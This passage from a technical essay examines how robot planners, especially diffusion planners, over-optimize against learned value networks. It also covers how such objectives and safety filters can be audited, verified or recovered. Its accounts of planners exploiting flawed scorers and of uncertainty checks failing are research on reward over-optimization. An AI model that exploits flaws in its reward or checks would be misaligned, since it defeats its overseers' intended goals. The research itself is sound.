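One compromise is to let operators change the task terms of the objective freely, but require a second person to approve changes to the safety terms and the guidance scale. This makes some corrections slower but protects against misuse. The task terms also need limits, because a large enough reward for early contact could outweigh any fixed penalty for breaking the vase.

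### Questions for the formula and for the whole system

For a planner with a written objective, the auditor's questions differ in how much evidence they need.

| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Which parts of a plan affect its score? | The formula |
| How much delay is worth one broken vase? | The formula and its units |
| Which test plans did the last change affect? | Both versions of the formula |
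| Does the formula cover the important hazards? | The formula and independent knowledge of the task |
| How often will the planner choose an unsafe plan? | The formula, guidance scale, sampler, prior and typical inputs |
| What will the robot do without the objective? | The prior and unguided test runs |
| Will the robot avoid the real vase? | The complete planner, the hazard map and tests of the robot's motion |
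| Which objective produced yesterday's accident? | A log of every plan's objective, scale and inputs |
| Who could have changed it? | Access records |

An auditor can answer the first two questions from the formula alone, and the third by comparing two versions of it. Reviewers most often have to answer these questions before a change takes effect, so a written objective is useful to them. But a single learned term in the sum can make the formula insufficient. If the engineer replaced the distance term with a network that rates how tidy the table looks, the auditor could no longer tell which parts of a plan affect its score, or how much tidiness would offset a broken vase.

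## What goes wrong when the objective is a learned value network?

A learned value network sometimes gives a bad plan a high score, and a planner that searches for high scores is likely to find such plans. The result is over-optimization, where the learned score rises while the true objective falls. Developers accept this risk because many objectives are hard to use except as a learned network.

Rewards are often sparse. If a robot earns a reward only at its destination, a plan that stops just short scores the same as one that never moves, and the gradient is zero for both. A network that predicts future reward gives the planner a nonzero gradient to follow. Plans can also end before the consequences of an action appear. Diffuser's locomotion plans cover 32 steps, so a formula applied to the plan alone would miss a fall at step 40 that a lunge at step 30 made likely. People also can't write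 some of their preferences as a formula, even when they can watch two clips of a running robot and pick the better one.

Learned guidance can work well. On nine locomotion datasets, Diffuser averaged 77.5 with its return predictor, about the same as IQL's 77.0 and well above the 51.9 for simple imitation of the recorded trajectories. But Janner and colleagues trained the return predictor on the same trajectories as the prior, so both networks become unreliable when guidance pushes a plan away from that data.

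Janner and colleagues cut the guidance scale from 0.1 to 0.0001 for one of the three hopper datasets and don't explain why. All three datasets use the same robot, so a scale that suits one value network can be a thousand times too strong for another, even when both predict the same kind of reward.

### Searching harder against a learned score

The most detailed measurements of over-optimization in a planner come from Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*. Their planner isn't a diffusion model. It uses model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which works as follows at every time step:

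1. Take the plan that a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate recordings, would follow from here.
2. Make 256 noisy copies of its next 20 actions.
3. Predict where each copy leads and compute its learned return $\hat J$.
4. Give each copy a weight proportional to $\exp(\hat J/\lambda)$.
5. Average the copies with these weights, carry out the first action, and start again.

The temperature $\lambda$ sets how hard the planner searches. All copies count about equally when $\lambda$ is high, but only the top-scoring copy counts as $\lambda$ approaches zero. Bakshi and Bose call $\lambda=3$ gentle search and $\lambda=0.01$ hard search.

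The scorer is a small network trained so that its scores predict which of two recorded clips a labeler will pick as better. Crowd workers had labeled 2,000 pairs for each of two simulated robots, one that runs (the cheetah) and one that hops. For a simulated arm that opens a drawer or slides a plate, the labels came from a program that imitates a fallible person, or from Bakshi and Bose themselves. They planned with the true simulator, so a wrong prediction of the physics couldn't cause a failure.

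The table gives the true return.

| Method | Cheetah, crowd labels | Hopper, crowd labels | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no search | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Gentle search, learned score | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search, learned score | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |

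The largest drop was 76%, from 898 to 216. Hard search with human labels opened the drawer in 0 of 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it in 10 of 10. The hopper result is less clear, because hard search did worse than the cloned policy even with the true reward. A 20-step plan ends too soon to show that the robot will fall later.

The usual accuracy test did not reveal the problem. On comparisons that Bakshi and Bose held out of training, the scorers matched the labels 75% to 97% of the time, and the scorer trained on human labels had the highest accuracy but the worst result in the table.

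That test uses pairs of recorded clips, but planning depends on how the scorer ranks 256 small variations of a single plan. The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels was 88% accurate, but its scores for the planner's own candidates had only a 0.07 correlation with their true returns. The hopper scorer's step-by-step scores, by contrast, barely correlated with the true reward on the recordings (0.08), yet it ranked the planner's candidates fairly well (0.66).

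The human labels failed because of the 55 pairs, out of 300, that the labeler couldn't tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in the correct order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they left out the 55 close pairs and ordered the rest correctly, hard search never opened the drawer. Leaving out 55 random pairs instead did not cause this failure. People can easily rank clearly different motions, but the planner has to choose between nearly identical reaches. In the recorded failures, the arm pulled about 10 centimeters short of the handle.

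More labels helped on some tasks. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search became safe on the drawer task, scoring 948, but still scored only 319 on the plate task. On a third arm task, opening a window, search against the learned score improved the true return at every label count. So over-optimization is not inevitable, but success on one task is only weak evidence that search will succeed on another.

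When the true return falls, the learned score sometimes rises and sometimes falls too. It rose on the drawer with synthetic labels, where the arm moved to a corner of the workspace that the recordings never covered and the scorer rated highly. On the plate, and with human labels, the scorer's rating of what the robot had done also fell. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the planner pursuing plans that look good at one step but not at the next. An operator who monitored only the learned score would see apparent progress in the first case and signs of trouble in the second.

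### How much a wrong score can cost

Bakshi and Bose also prove a limit on the damage. Suppose the planner's $N$ plans start with equal weight, and the search multiplies the weight of plan $i$ by $w_i$, so the $w_i$ average to 1. Let $J_i$ be a plan's true return, measured on the same scale as the learned return $\hat J_i$, and let $e_i=\hat J_i-J_i$ be the scorer's error. The gain from searching is the rise in the weighted average return. The learned gain exceeds the true gain by

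$$\frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)(e_i-\bar e),$$

where $\bar e$ is the average error. We can subtract $\bar e$ freely because the terms $w_i-1$ add up to zero, so an error that affects every plan equally does no harm. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average product of two quantities to the product of their root-mean-square sizes. This gives

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\text{learned gain}-\sigma_e\,s,\qquad s=\sqrt{\tfrac1N\sum_i(w_i-1)^2}.$$

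The error spread $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the error across the $N$ plans. The distance moved, $s$, is the search's distance from equal weights. The worst-case loss is $s\sigma_e$. If the planner divides all the weight equally among the $k$ best-scoring plans, then $s=\sqrt{N/k-1}$.

Suppose, for example, that the scores the scorer gives the plans follow a normal distribution, and that the standard deviation of the errors is 0.2 times that of the scores.

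| Selection | Learned gain | Distance moved | Worst-case error | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Best of 256 | 2.8 | 16.0 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
| Equal weight on the best 10 of 256 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Best of 10,000 | 3.9 | 100 | 20.0 | −16.1 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of 256 plans could leave the robot worse off than choosing at random, but spreading the weight over the ten highest-scoring plans guarantees a gain. Adding candidates weakens the guarantee for the single highest-scoring plan, because the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of candidates while the highest score grows much more slowly.

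An error spread of 0.2 is optimistic, because it corresponds to a correlation of 0.98 between learned and true returns, while the drawer scorer's correlation was 0.07. Bakshi and Bose show that no weighting of the plans can guarantee a gain if the error spread is as large as the scorer's own spread.

The −0.4 loss is possible but unlikely. It occurs when the scorer overrates the chosen plan by 3.2 and rates the others almost correctly. If the errors were normally distributed and unrelated to the true returns, the highest-scoring of 256 plans would still gain about 2.7 on average. But a search for the highest score will pick a badly overrated plan if one is among the candidates, and a planner that replans at every step has many chances to encounter one. Bakshi and Bose examined single decisions in 13 settings. Hard search had a higher average gain than the most cautious possible rule in ten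 of them, but its worst decision in each of the 13 settings lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations of true return.

### Setting the search strength from 100 comparisons

To use the bound, a developer needs the error spread on the planner's own candidates. Bakshi and Bose estimate it from 100 pairs of those candidates. Someone ranks each pair, and $c$ is the share that the scorer orders the same way. For normally distributed returns, the correlation is then

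$$\hat\rho=\sin\!\big(\pi(c-\tfrac12)\big),$$

and the error spread is $\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$ times the scorer's own spread. A scorer that orders 75 of the 100 pairs correctly has an estimated error spread of 0.71. To reach 0.2, it would have to get about 94 right.

The planner then gives zero weight to plans below a cutoff score and weights the others in proportion to how far they exceed it. It adjusts the temperature until $\lambda s$ equals the estimated error spread. Bakshi and Bose prove that these weights give the best worst-case result if the estimate is correct. If the scorer orders at most half the pairs correctly, the rule turns the search off.

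With 500 synthetic labels, the arm then succeeded in every run on both the drawer and the plate, and kept 94% and 86% of the cloned policy's return. With the human-label scorer, the rule always turned the search off, and the arm again opened the drawer every time. This was the safest of the fixes they tested, but on both arm tasks the robot would have done better by following the cloned policy alone. On the hopper, the rule did beat the cloned policy, 539 to 502.

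These tests ranked the 100 pairs by true return, which is available only in a simulator. When one of the authors ranked them instead, for a scorer trained on that author's own labels, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it opened in all 10. Part of the problem was that both people called about 70% of the pairs ties, and the easy pairs that remained made the scorer look better than it was. Correcting for ties raised the 5 of 10 to 10 of 10. But such a correction cannot reveal a mistake that the labeler passed on to the scorer, because both then overrate the same plans, and the estimated error spread is low where it should be high.

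Training several scorers and comparing them has a similar weakness. Scorers trained on the same labels share errors, and their disagreement underestimated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8. Collecting labels from the planner's own trajectories worked better. When half of the 500 drawer labels came from these trajectories, hard search scored 834 instead of 504. Adding a penalty for disagreement among five scorers raised the score to 975, above the cloned policy's 898.

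The evidence is limited because it comes from a preprint with simulated robots, small networks, two human labelers for the arm tasks and mostly ten runs per setting. Bakshi and Bose disclose that they used an AI system for the code, derivations and writing, and that they reviewed all of it. Readers can check the central inequality by hand in a few lines.

### What carries over to diffusion planners

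MPPI multiplies the equal weights of its candidates by $\exp(\hat J/\lambda)$. Guidance in a diffusion planner similarly aims to multiply the prior's probabilities by $\exp(\alpha\hat J)$, so the prior replaces MPPI's noisy copies and the guidance scale $\alpha$ replaces $1/\lambda$.

The bound therefore applies unchanged to a planner that samples plans from the prior and executes the one with the highest learned score, since the derivation doesn't depend on where the plans came from. It also holds for exact sampling from the reweighted distribution. It gives no useful guarantee for gradient guidance, which can drift to plans that the prior would almost never produce. For such plans, the factor $w$ is very large, and so is the worst-case error.

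We can only infer how large the losses would be in a diffusion planner. They could be smaller than with MPPI, whose candidates are jittery copies of one plan. That jitter alone lowered true return by between 0.7 and 2.2 standard deviations. Samples from a diffusion prior look more like the recordings, so a scorer trained on those recordings should rank them better. But gradient guidance could make the losses larger, because it moves plans directly towards whatever raises the score instead of choosing from a fixed list.

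Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, found that common guidance methods pull samples too strongly toward high reward even when the reward is exactly right. They studied a case that can be solved by hand, with a Gaussian prior of variance $\sigma^2$ and a reward of $-\lambda$ times the squared distance to a target. They analyzed guidance that estimates the outcome from a single random clean sample. On average, this gives the gradient of the expected reward, as would a perfectly trained version of Diffuser's return predictor. The values in the table come from their formulas.

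| Strength, $\lambda\sigma^2$ | Shift towards the target, exact | Shift, guided | Variance left, exact | Variance left, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 19% | 83% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 33% | 14% |
| 3 | 86% | 126% | 14% | 0.2% |

At low guidance strength, the guided samples nearly match the reweighted distribution. At high strength, they overshoot the target and cluster far more tightly than they should. With a learned score, this would concentrate the plans around a peak that might be an error. Using more random samples per step reduces the mismatch only slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi instead weaken the guidance while the sample is still noisy, using a formula that recovers the exact result in this simple case and needs no extra computation.

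### Evidence from diffusion planners

A learned guidance term in a diffusion planner proved exploitable in an experiment meant to make plans more reliable. To detect infeasible plans, such as those that pass through walls, Lee, Kim and Choi (2023, *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*) add noise to a finished plan, denoise it, and measure how far the result is from the original. They call this distance the restoration gap. A feasible plan usually comes back almost unchanged, while the prior tends to turn an infeasible one into something else. In the large maze, plans that went through walls had larger gaps than normal plans.

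Measuring the gap for every plan at every denoising step would be slow, so Lee and colleagues trained a network to predict it. The sampler then follows the gradient of the predicted return minus a multiple of the predicted gap. The gap predictor was meant to check the planner, but it becomes part of the objective once the sampler optimizes against it. Lee and colleagues found that errors in the predictor could steer plans in the wrong direction. When they increased the planning budget in the large maze, the sampler produced adversarial plans and performance fell.

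Their remedy uses an attribution map, which estimates how much each part of the plan contributed to the predicted gap. An infeasible plan usually goes wrong over a sequence of moves, so they treat isolated spikes in the map as a sign that the predictor is responding to an outlier, and they penalize sharp changes in the map. Every penalty strength they tried worked better than no penalty.

| Task | Diffuser | With gap predictor | With gap predictor and map penalty |
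|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, fixed goal | 123.5 | 135.4 | 143.9 |
| Large maze, new goal each episode | 141.2 | 148.3 | 150.9 |
| Locomotion, average | 75.3 | 81.2 | 81.6 |
| Block stacking, average of two tasks | 48.8 | 58.2 | 61.0 |

The gap predictor helped even without the penalty, so an exploitable network can still be better than none. The penalty mattered most in the large maze with a fixed goal. It made almost no difference in locomotion, where plans are shorter and where Lee and colleagues suggest the gap is easier to learn.

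Experiments that vary the guidance scale also show that too much guidance lowers performance. *Diffusion Self-Weighted Guidance for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose system generates single actions, reports the best results at scales of 10 or 15, weak results below 5 and a drop above 20. The paper attributes the drop to samples unlike the training data. In *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), performance rises as the scale increases from 1, peaks at about 3 for locomotion tasks and 5 for manipulation tasks, and then falls. This planner's guidance comes from a goal label built into the diffusion model, not from a separate value network. Lu and colleagues, in their comparison of diffusion planners, tuned the weight of gradient guidance for each task between 0.001 and 10. Scales from different systems aren't comparable,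 since each multiplies a different quantity.

These curves are consistent with over-optimization but don't prove it. Return would also fall at high scales if the score were perfect and the sampler inexact, as in Dandapanthula and Boffi's example. Separating the two causes would require comparing a learned score with the true reward at the same scales, as Bakshi and Bose did for MPPI.

Other studies have found that searching against a learned score improves results. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) reports strong locomotion scores from searching a diffusion policy's samples with a pretrained value network. According to the survey *No Free Checker* (2026), RoboMonkey, a robot system that scores many sampled actions with a learned verifier, makes smaller errors as the number of samples grows. Bakshi and Bose's own test of this kind of selection suggests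 that these findings are compatible with theirs, because more search helps as long as the scorer ranks the extra candidates well. Picking the best of several noisy actions always beat taking a single one when the verifier was trained on 2,000 pairs, but with 500 pairs it did worse than a single action from 16 candidates upwards on both tasks.

Developers can make learned guidance more cautious in several ways. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) uses deliberately low value estimates and applies guidance only in the last denoising steps, so that the value network scores fewer samples unlike its training data. *RS-Diffuser* (2026) predicts the whole range of returns a plan might bring, which lets a user favor plans whose bad outcomes are tolerable. That range accounts for randomness in the outcome but not for the network's own errors, so a narrow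 range of high returns can still be entirely wrong.

### Does the prior limit the damage?

Because the prior makes bizarre plans unlikely, it should also limit the damage from a wrong score. *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration* gives some support for this with a theoretical account of why return guidance stalls at the edge of the data. Beyond that edge, the learned gradient weakens and stops pointing in a useful direction, while random movement across the plan's many entries keeps pushing it off course. The planner therefore gets stuck near the edge.

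Users can also adjust the guidance weight, which *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) presents as a setting that trades closeness to the data against improvement on it. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds closeness into training by penalizing departures from the recorded behavior while learning which starting noise leads to high-value plans. This makes swapping objectives harder because each one requires training another network.

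Staying close to the data limits how far the planner can go wrong, but it doesn't ensure that its plans improve. Bakshi and Bose plotted the true return against a measure of how far the search had moved from its starting distribution. For the cheetah and the hopper, the return first rose and then fell, so a moderate amount of search was best. For the drawer and the plate with 500 labels, the return fell from the start, so even a small move away from the cloned policy's candidates made the plans worse.

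A strong prior against bizarre movements doesn't protect against the many bad plans that consist of ordinary ones. An arm that stops 10 centimeters short of a handle makes a movement that any robot might make, and recordings of mixed quality probably include such near misses. Suppose one recorded attempt in ten is a near miss and the rest are successes, the sampler is exact, and the value network mistakenly scores near misses 3 points above successes at a guidance scale of 1. The planner would then choose a near miss 69% of the time.

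Replanning weakens the protection further. Each new plan starts where the last action left the robot, so a series of small, plausible mistakes can lead to states that the recordings rarely cover. In most settings where search did harm, the scorer ranked plans less accurately in the states that hard search reached than in those the cloned policy visited. A diffusion prior would also have had less data about such states.

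Work on images suggests that a pull towards the original model mostly delays the exploitation of flaws in a score. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained image generators to maximize various scores, some of them learned from human preferences. The models learned shortcuts, such as leaving out backgrounds or repeating a style that scored well. Penalizing divergence from the original model slowed the rise in the score, but at the same score, the shortcuts looked much the same. Also optimizing a second, complementary score reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The comparison with planners is only suggestive, because training changed these models' weights, whereas a guided planner keeps its prior fixed. The corresponding risk for a planner is that raising the guidance scale until the learned score reaches a target removes the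 protection that the prior gave at lower scales.

A value network's reliability therefore depends on the planner that uses it. A network that ranks one prior's plans well at a low scale may rank that prior's plans badly at a higher scale, or rank another prior's plans badly. Chen and Fleming exchanged value networks successfully, but only between diffusion models that had learned the same tasks. After a larger change to the prior, sampler or scale, the 100 comparisons used to set a safe search strength would no longer represent the plans the network has to score, and someone would have to collect new ones.

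## Can a learned value network be audited?

An auditor can score test plans with a separate value network, as with a written objective. If the goals were instead learned as part of a policy's weights, the auditor can only observe the policy's behavior.

Access to the learned reward matters when different goals lead to the same behavior. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a system that learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as the system can reach A, it goes there and looks correct. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. An auditor with access to the learned reward could have scored B and C beforehand and found the mistake.

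The separate objective is therefore easier to examine, but an auditor can spot an error in its scores only if they test the right plan and know roughly what its score should be.

### Measuring the distance between two objectives

An auditor may have a trusted reward function to compare the network with, as is often the case in a simulator. Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, because two reward functions can have different values everywhere and still lead to the same behavior. For example, a function that gives 1 point per meter and deducts 5 for a collision ranks all plans in the same order as one that gives 100 per meter and deducts 500.

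The timing of rewards can also differ. In a corridor with a goal three steps away, one function might give 3 points on arrival, while another gives 1 point for each step towards the goal and subtracts 1 for each step away. Reaching the goal earns 3 points under both, and pacing back and forth earns nothing. The second function is the first plus a term $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, known as potential shaping, where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after a step, $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Here $\gamma$ is 1, and $\Phi$ is the number of steps gained, except at the goal, where it is zero. Over an unlimited run with discounting, the added terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting state, so they don't change which behavior is best.

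Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC, ignores both kinds of difference. It first removes the shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the capital letters $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are randomly drawn states and actions. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0 and exactly opposite ones a distance of 1.

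Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a task in which a ball must get around a wall. They trained four reward networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 units. They also hand-wrote a misleading reward function, called Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way state, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives each function's distance from the true reward, measured on three sets of transitions, and the true return of a policy trained on it.

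| Reward function | Distance, random movements | Distance, expert movements | Distance, mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
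| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

EPIC correctly separated the two good networks from the two bad ones without training a policy. But on the expert's movements, it could not distinguish Mirage from the true reward, because the expert never went near the trap. Gleave and colleagues conclude that any black-box test is informative only about the transitions it covers. They prove that a small EPIC distance limits the loss from optimizing the wrong reward, but the limit is proportional to $K$, which measures how much more often a transition occurs under the resulting policy than in the test data. If the test data come from the expert and the policy heads for the trap, $K$ is very large.

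*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances between reward functions with stronger guarantees. A small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, relative to the range of returns possible in the environment. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random problems with 32 states, STARC's correlation with the actual loss was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

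The theorems assume a finite number of states, and estimates in continuous problems can be far off. In a test on a simulated arm with 11 state variables, the estimated distance between the true reward and a reshaped copy of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71. An auditor could therefore use STARC to rank candidate networks in such a problem, but not to decide whether one is close enough. The tests used random or hand-written rewards, not trained networks.

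For diffusion planners, the bigger problem is that rewards these metrics treat as equivalent can produce different plans. EPIC and STARC ignore scale because it doesn't affect which behavior is optimal, but a guided planner weights each plan by $\exp(\mathcal J)$, so scale affects what it samples. In the shortcut example, where the prior favors the shortcut nine to one, a penalty of 5 leaves a 5.7% chance of taking it. Dividing the objective by ten raises that chance to 85%, yet both metrics put the new objective at distance 0 from the original. Shaping can also change which plans are sampled, because plans are finite. A plan that stops one step short of the goal in the corridor earns nothing under the first function and 2 points under the second.

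Many value networks also score a whole plan at once, while EPIC and STARC compare rewards for single transitions. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses TAC, which compares how two functions rank whole trajectories. TAC depends on a large and varied set of test trajectories, and even then the network can rank the planner's own candidates poorly.

All these measures need something to compare the network with. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances for datasets that contain the true rewards. When there is no true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest training several networks by different methods and trusting the largest group that agrees. This helps only if the networks' mistakes are independent, and Bakshi and Bose found that scorers trained on the same labels share mistakes. It is safer to use the measures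 to compare a retrained value network with its previous version. This needs no true reward, but it shows only whether the objective has changed, not whether it has improved.

### Proving that a barrier network is correct

Checking a network at sampled points can always miss a mirage, whereas formal verification proves that the network has a stated property everywhere in a region. It suits neural barrier functions, which are trained networks, because the barrier condition is exactly the property to prove.

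The proofs are easiest for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the state space into regions and is linear within each one. For example, $b(x)=1-\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$ has two units and two regions, and it is non-negative for $x$ between −1 and 1. At $x=1$ its slope is −1. If the system moves according to $\dot x=-x$, its velocity there is also −1. The product of slope and velocity is then 1, so $b$ is rising and the system stays in that interval. If the system moves according to $\dot x=x$, the product is −1 and the system leaves.

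*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proves that a system with fixed dynamics stays inside the boundary if and only if this product passes the check in every region the boundary runs through. The method can therefore also prove that a barrier network is wrong. Many earlier checks used stricter conditions than necessary, so a valid network could fail them.

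Other activation functions produce curves instead of flat pieces. For these, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its gradient and the system's motion over a small region. If the worst values allowed by the bounds satisfy the condition, it holds throughout the region. Otherwise the program splits the region and checks each part. The method can handle larger networks than earlier general-purpose solvers could, but the researchers still name network size and the number of state variables as the main obstacles.

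Verification is fast for small problems. *SEEV* (2024) reports exact verification in 2.5 seconds for a network of 256 neurons and 3.3 seconds for one of 512 on the Darboux system, a standard test problem with two state variables. The method saves time by checking most pieces of the boundary with a quick sufficient condition.

Auditing a network gets harder as the number of state variables grows. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) measured its algorithm's run time on networks with a single hidden layer. With two inputs, going from 32 to 64 neurons roughly quadrupled the median run time. Each neuron corresponds to a line across the input plane, and the maximum number of regions these lines can form also roughly quadruples, from 529 to 2,081. With $d$ inputs, the algorithm's run time grows like $N^d$ for $N$ neurons, so doubling the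 neurons multiplies it by $2^d$.

| System | State variables | Increase in run time from doubling the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 4 times |
| Ball in a maze | 4 | 16 times |
| Hopping robot | 11 | 2,048 times |
| Walking robot | 17 | about 131,000 times |

The last three rows are extrapolations from the formula, and better algorithms may need much less computation. But a value network for a diffusion planner has a far larger input than any of these, because it takes in a whole plan. For Diffuser's walking robot, a plan has 32 steps, each with 17 state variables and 6 action variables, for a total of 736 numbers.

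A proof also covers only what someone has specified. It depends on a given set of unsafe states and equations of motion, and if those equations are wrong, even a valid proof does not protect the robot. For a network that predicts human preferences, no formula defines the right answer, and if one existed, the planner could use it directly. An auditor might still verify partial properties, such as that the score never rises as the gripper moves closer to a vase. Vertovec and colleagues developed their gradient bounds for barrier functions, but such bounds are the right kind of tool for this.

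### Safety networks that work from images

Latent safety filters are meant for hazards that a robot has to recognize by sight, such as an open bottle about to tip over, which a barrier function of positions and speeds can't cover. One network compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, the latent state. A second predicts how an action will change the latent state, and a third estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure. If the estimate is too low, the filter overrides the planner's command.

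The proofs described above don't carry over easily to a latent filter, because its equations of motion are a learned network. A proof would cover the predicted lists of numbers, not the real bottle. If the first network produces the same list for an open bottle and a closed one, the later parts of the filter can't distinguish the two.

Developers can add an uncertainty estimate, often by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree, and have the filter treat high uncertainty as a danger. Bakshi and Bose's experiments give reasons for doubt, although they tested preference scorers, not safety filters. One scorer used small camera images of the drawer task. It ranked 87% of held-out pairs correctly, about as many as the scorer that received exact positions, yet hard search against the image-based scorer opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

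Bakshi and Bose also penalized plans on which five position-based scorers disagreed. With 500 synthetic labels, hard search then opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs, up from 11 of 20. With human labels, it succeeded in 1 of 10, compared with 0 of 20 without the penalty. They suggest that the scorers disagree when the planner reaches states the scorers overrate, but agree when it optimizes for noise in the scores. A safety filter with networks trained on the same recordings could fail in the same way.

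### Recovering an objective from two diffusion models

An auditor may also want to know what objective a diffusion model's weights encode. In *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023) recover an objective by comparing a base model, trained on varied or poor behavior, with an expert model, trained on behavior that serves an unknown goal. They look for the guidance term that would make the base model behave like the expert.

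At every noise level, a diffusion model in effect predicts the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy plan. The missing guidance term $\rho$ must therefore satisfy

$$\nabla\rho(\tau^i,i)=\nabla\log p_{\text{expert}}(\tau^i)-\nabla\log p_{\text{base}}(\tau^i).$$

If both models are exact, there is one such function, up to an added constant, and guiding the base model with it reproduces the expert's whole denoising process. In the shortcut example, a base model takes the shortcut 90% of the time, and a planner with a penalty of 5 takes it 5.7% of the time. Given only these two models, the formula makes the shortcut's score lower than the detour's by

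$$\log\frac{0.943}{0.1}-\log\frac{0.057}{0.9}=5.0,$$

which is the original penalty.

Trained models aren't exact, and the difference between their outputs may not be the gradient of any function. Following it around a loop could lead uphill all the way back to the start, which is impossible on a real landscape. Nuti and colleagues prove that a unique closest gradient field still exists, under a technical condition on the models, and approximate it by training a network:

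1. Take a plan from the data and add noise to it.
2. Run both diffusion models on the noisy plan and subtract their outputs.
3. Adjust the new network so that its gradient comes closer to this difference.

The method needs neither a simulator nor the original reward.

They first tested it in four mazes. In each, they trained a base model on random journeys and eight expert models on journeys to a fixed goal. When they drew the recovered reward as a heatmap, it peaked at the true goal in 78% of cases. New agents trained on the recovered reward earned about 80% of the return of agents trained on the true reward in the two simpler mazes, and between 65% and 69% in the two harder ones.

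For three robots that walk, run and hop, the base model was trained on low-reward recordings and the expert on high-reward ones. Steering the base model with the recovered reward raised its average score from 27.8 to 32.4. Most of the gain came from the walking robot, whose score rose from 28.2 to 38.4. Steering with a classifier trained to tell the two kinds of recording apart barely helped, with an average of 27.8. The recovered reward also improved a third model, not used in the extraction, from 71.4 to 78.8. Guidance with the exact reward function would have turned the base model into the expert, but an average of 32.4 is far from expert performance.

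The last test compared Stable Diffusion, an image generator with 859 million parameters, with Safe Stable Diffusion. The two have the same weights and differ only in the sampling loop, where the safer version adds an objective that steers images away from a set of undesirable prompts. Nuti and colleagues ran both versions on 4,703 prompts designed to elicit unsafe images and trained a reward network on the difference. The network could tell the two versions' outputs apart with over 90% accuracy. In the batches they examined, the images with the lowest rewards typically showed violent, hateful or otherwise disturbing content.

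This could help with a problem that isn't visible in the written objective. An auditor who has the robot dog's prior from before and after Huang and colleagues retrained it could try to extract the reward that the retraining left in its weights. However, the method recovers only differences between the base and the expert. If both take an unsafe shortcut 90% of the time, the shortcut cancels out and doesn't appear in the recovered reward.

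The recovered reward is also a neural network, so the auditor still has to interpret it. For the robots, Nuti and colleagues used the same type of network as Diffuser's value network. In most of the mazes, they used a small one with layers of 128, 64 and 32 units. They could draw the heatmap because a position in a maze has two coordinates, not because the network was small. Even in a maze, each cell shows an average over many partial trajectories, so the heatmap doesn't show whether the network rewards passing through quickly or slowly. For a robot with 17 state variables, a grid with only ten values per variable would have $10^{17}$ cells. An auditor could plot two variables at a time, but might miss an error that depends on a third.

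### Designs that leave less to audit

A developer can reduce what an auditor needs to find out about a value network by restricting the range of its score and keeping safety in a separate, written term. Suppose the program forces the network's score to lie between 0 and 5 and subtracts 12 from the score of any plan that breaks a written safety rule. Every unsafe plan then scores at least 7 points below every safe one, whatever the network has learned. If the prior favors unsafe plans nine to one, an auditor can calculate, without inspecting the network, that exact sampling at a guidance scale of 1 produces them at most 0.8% of the time.

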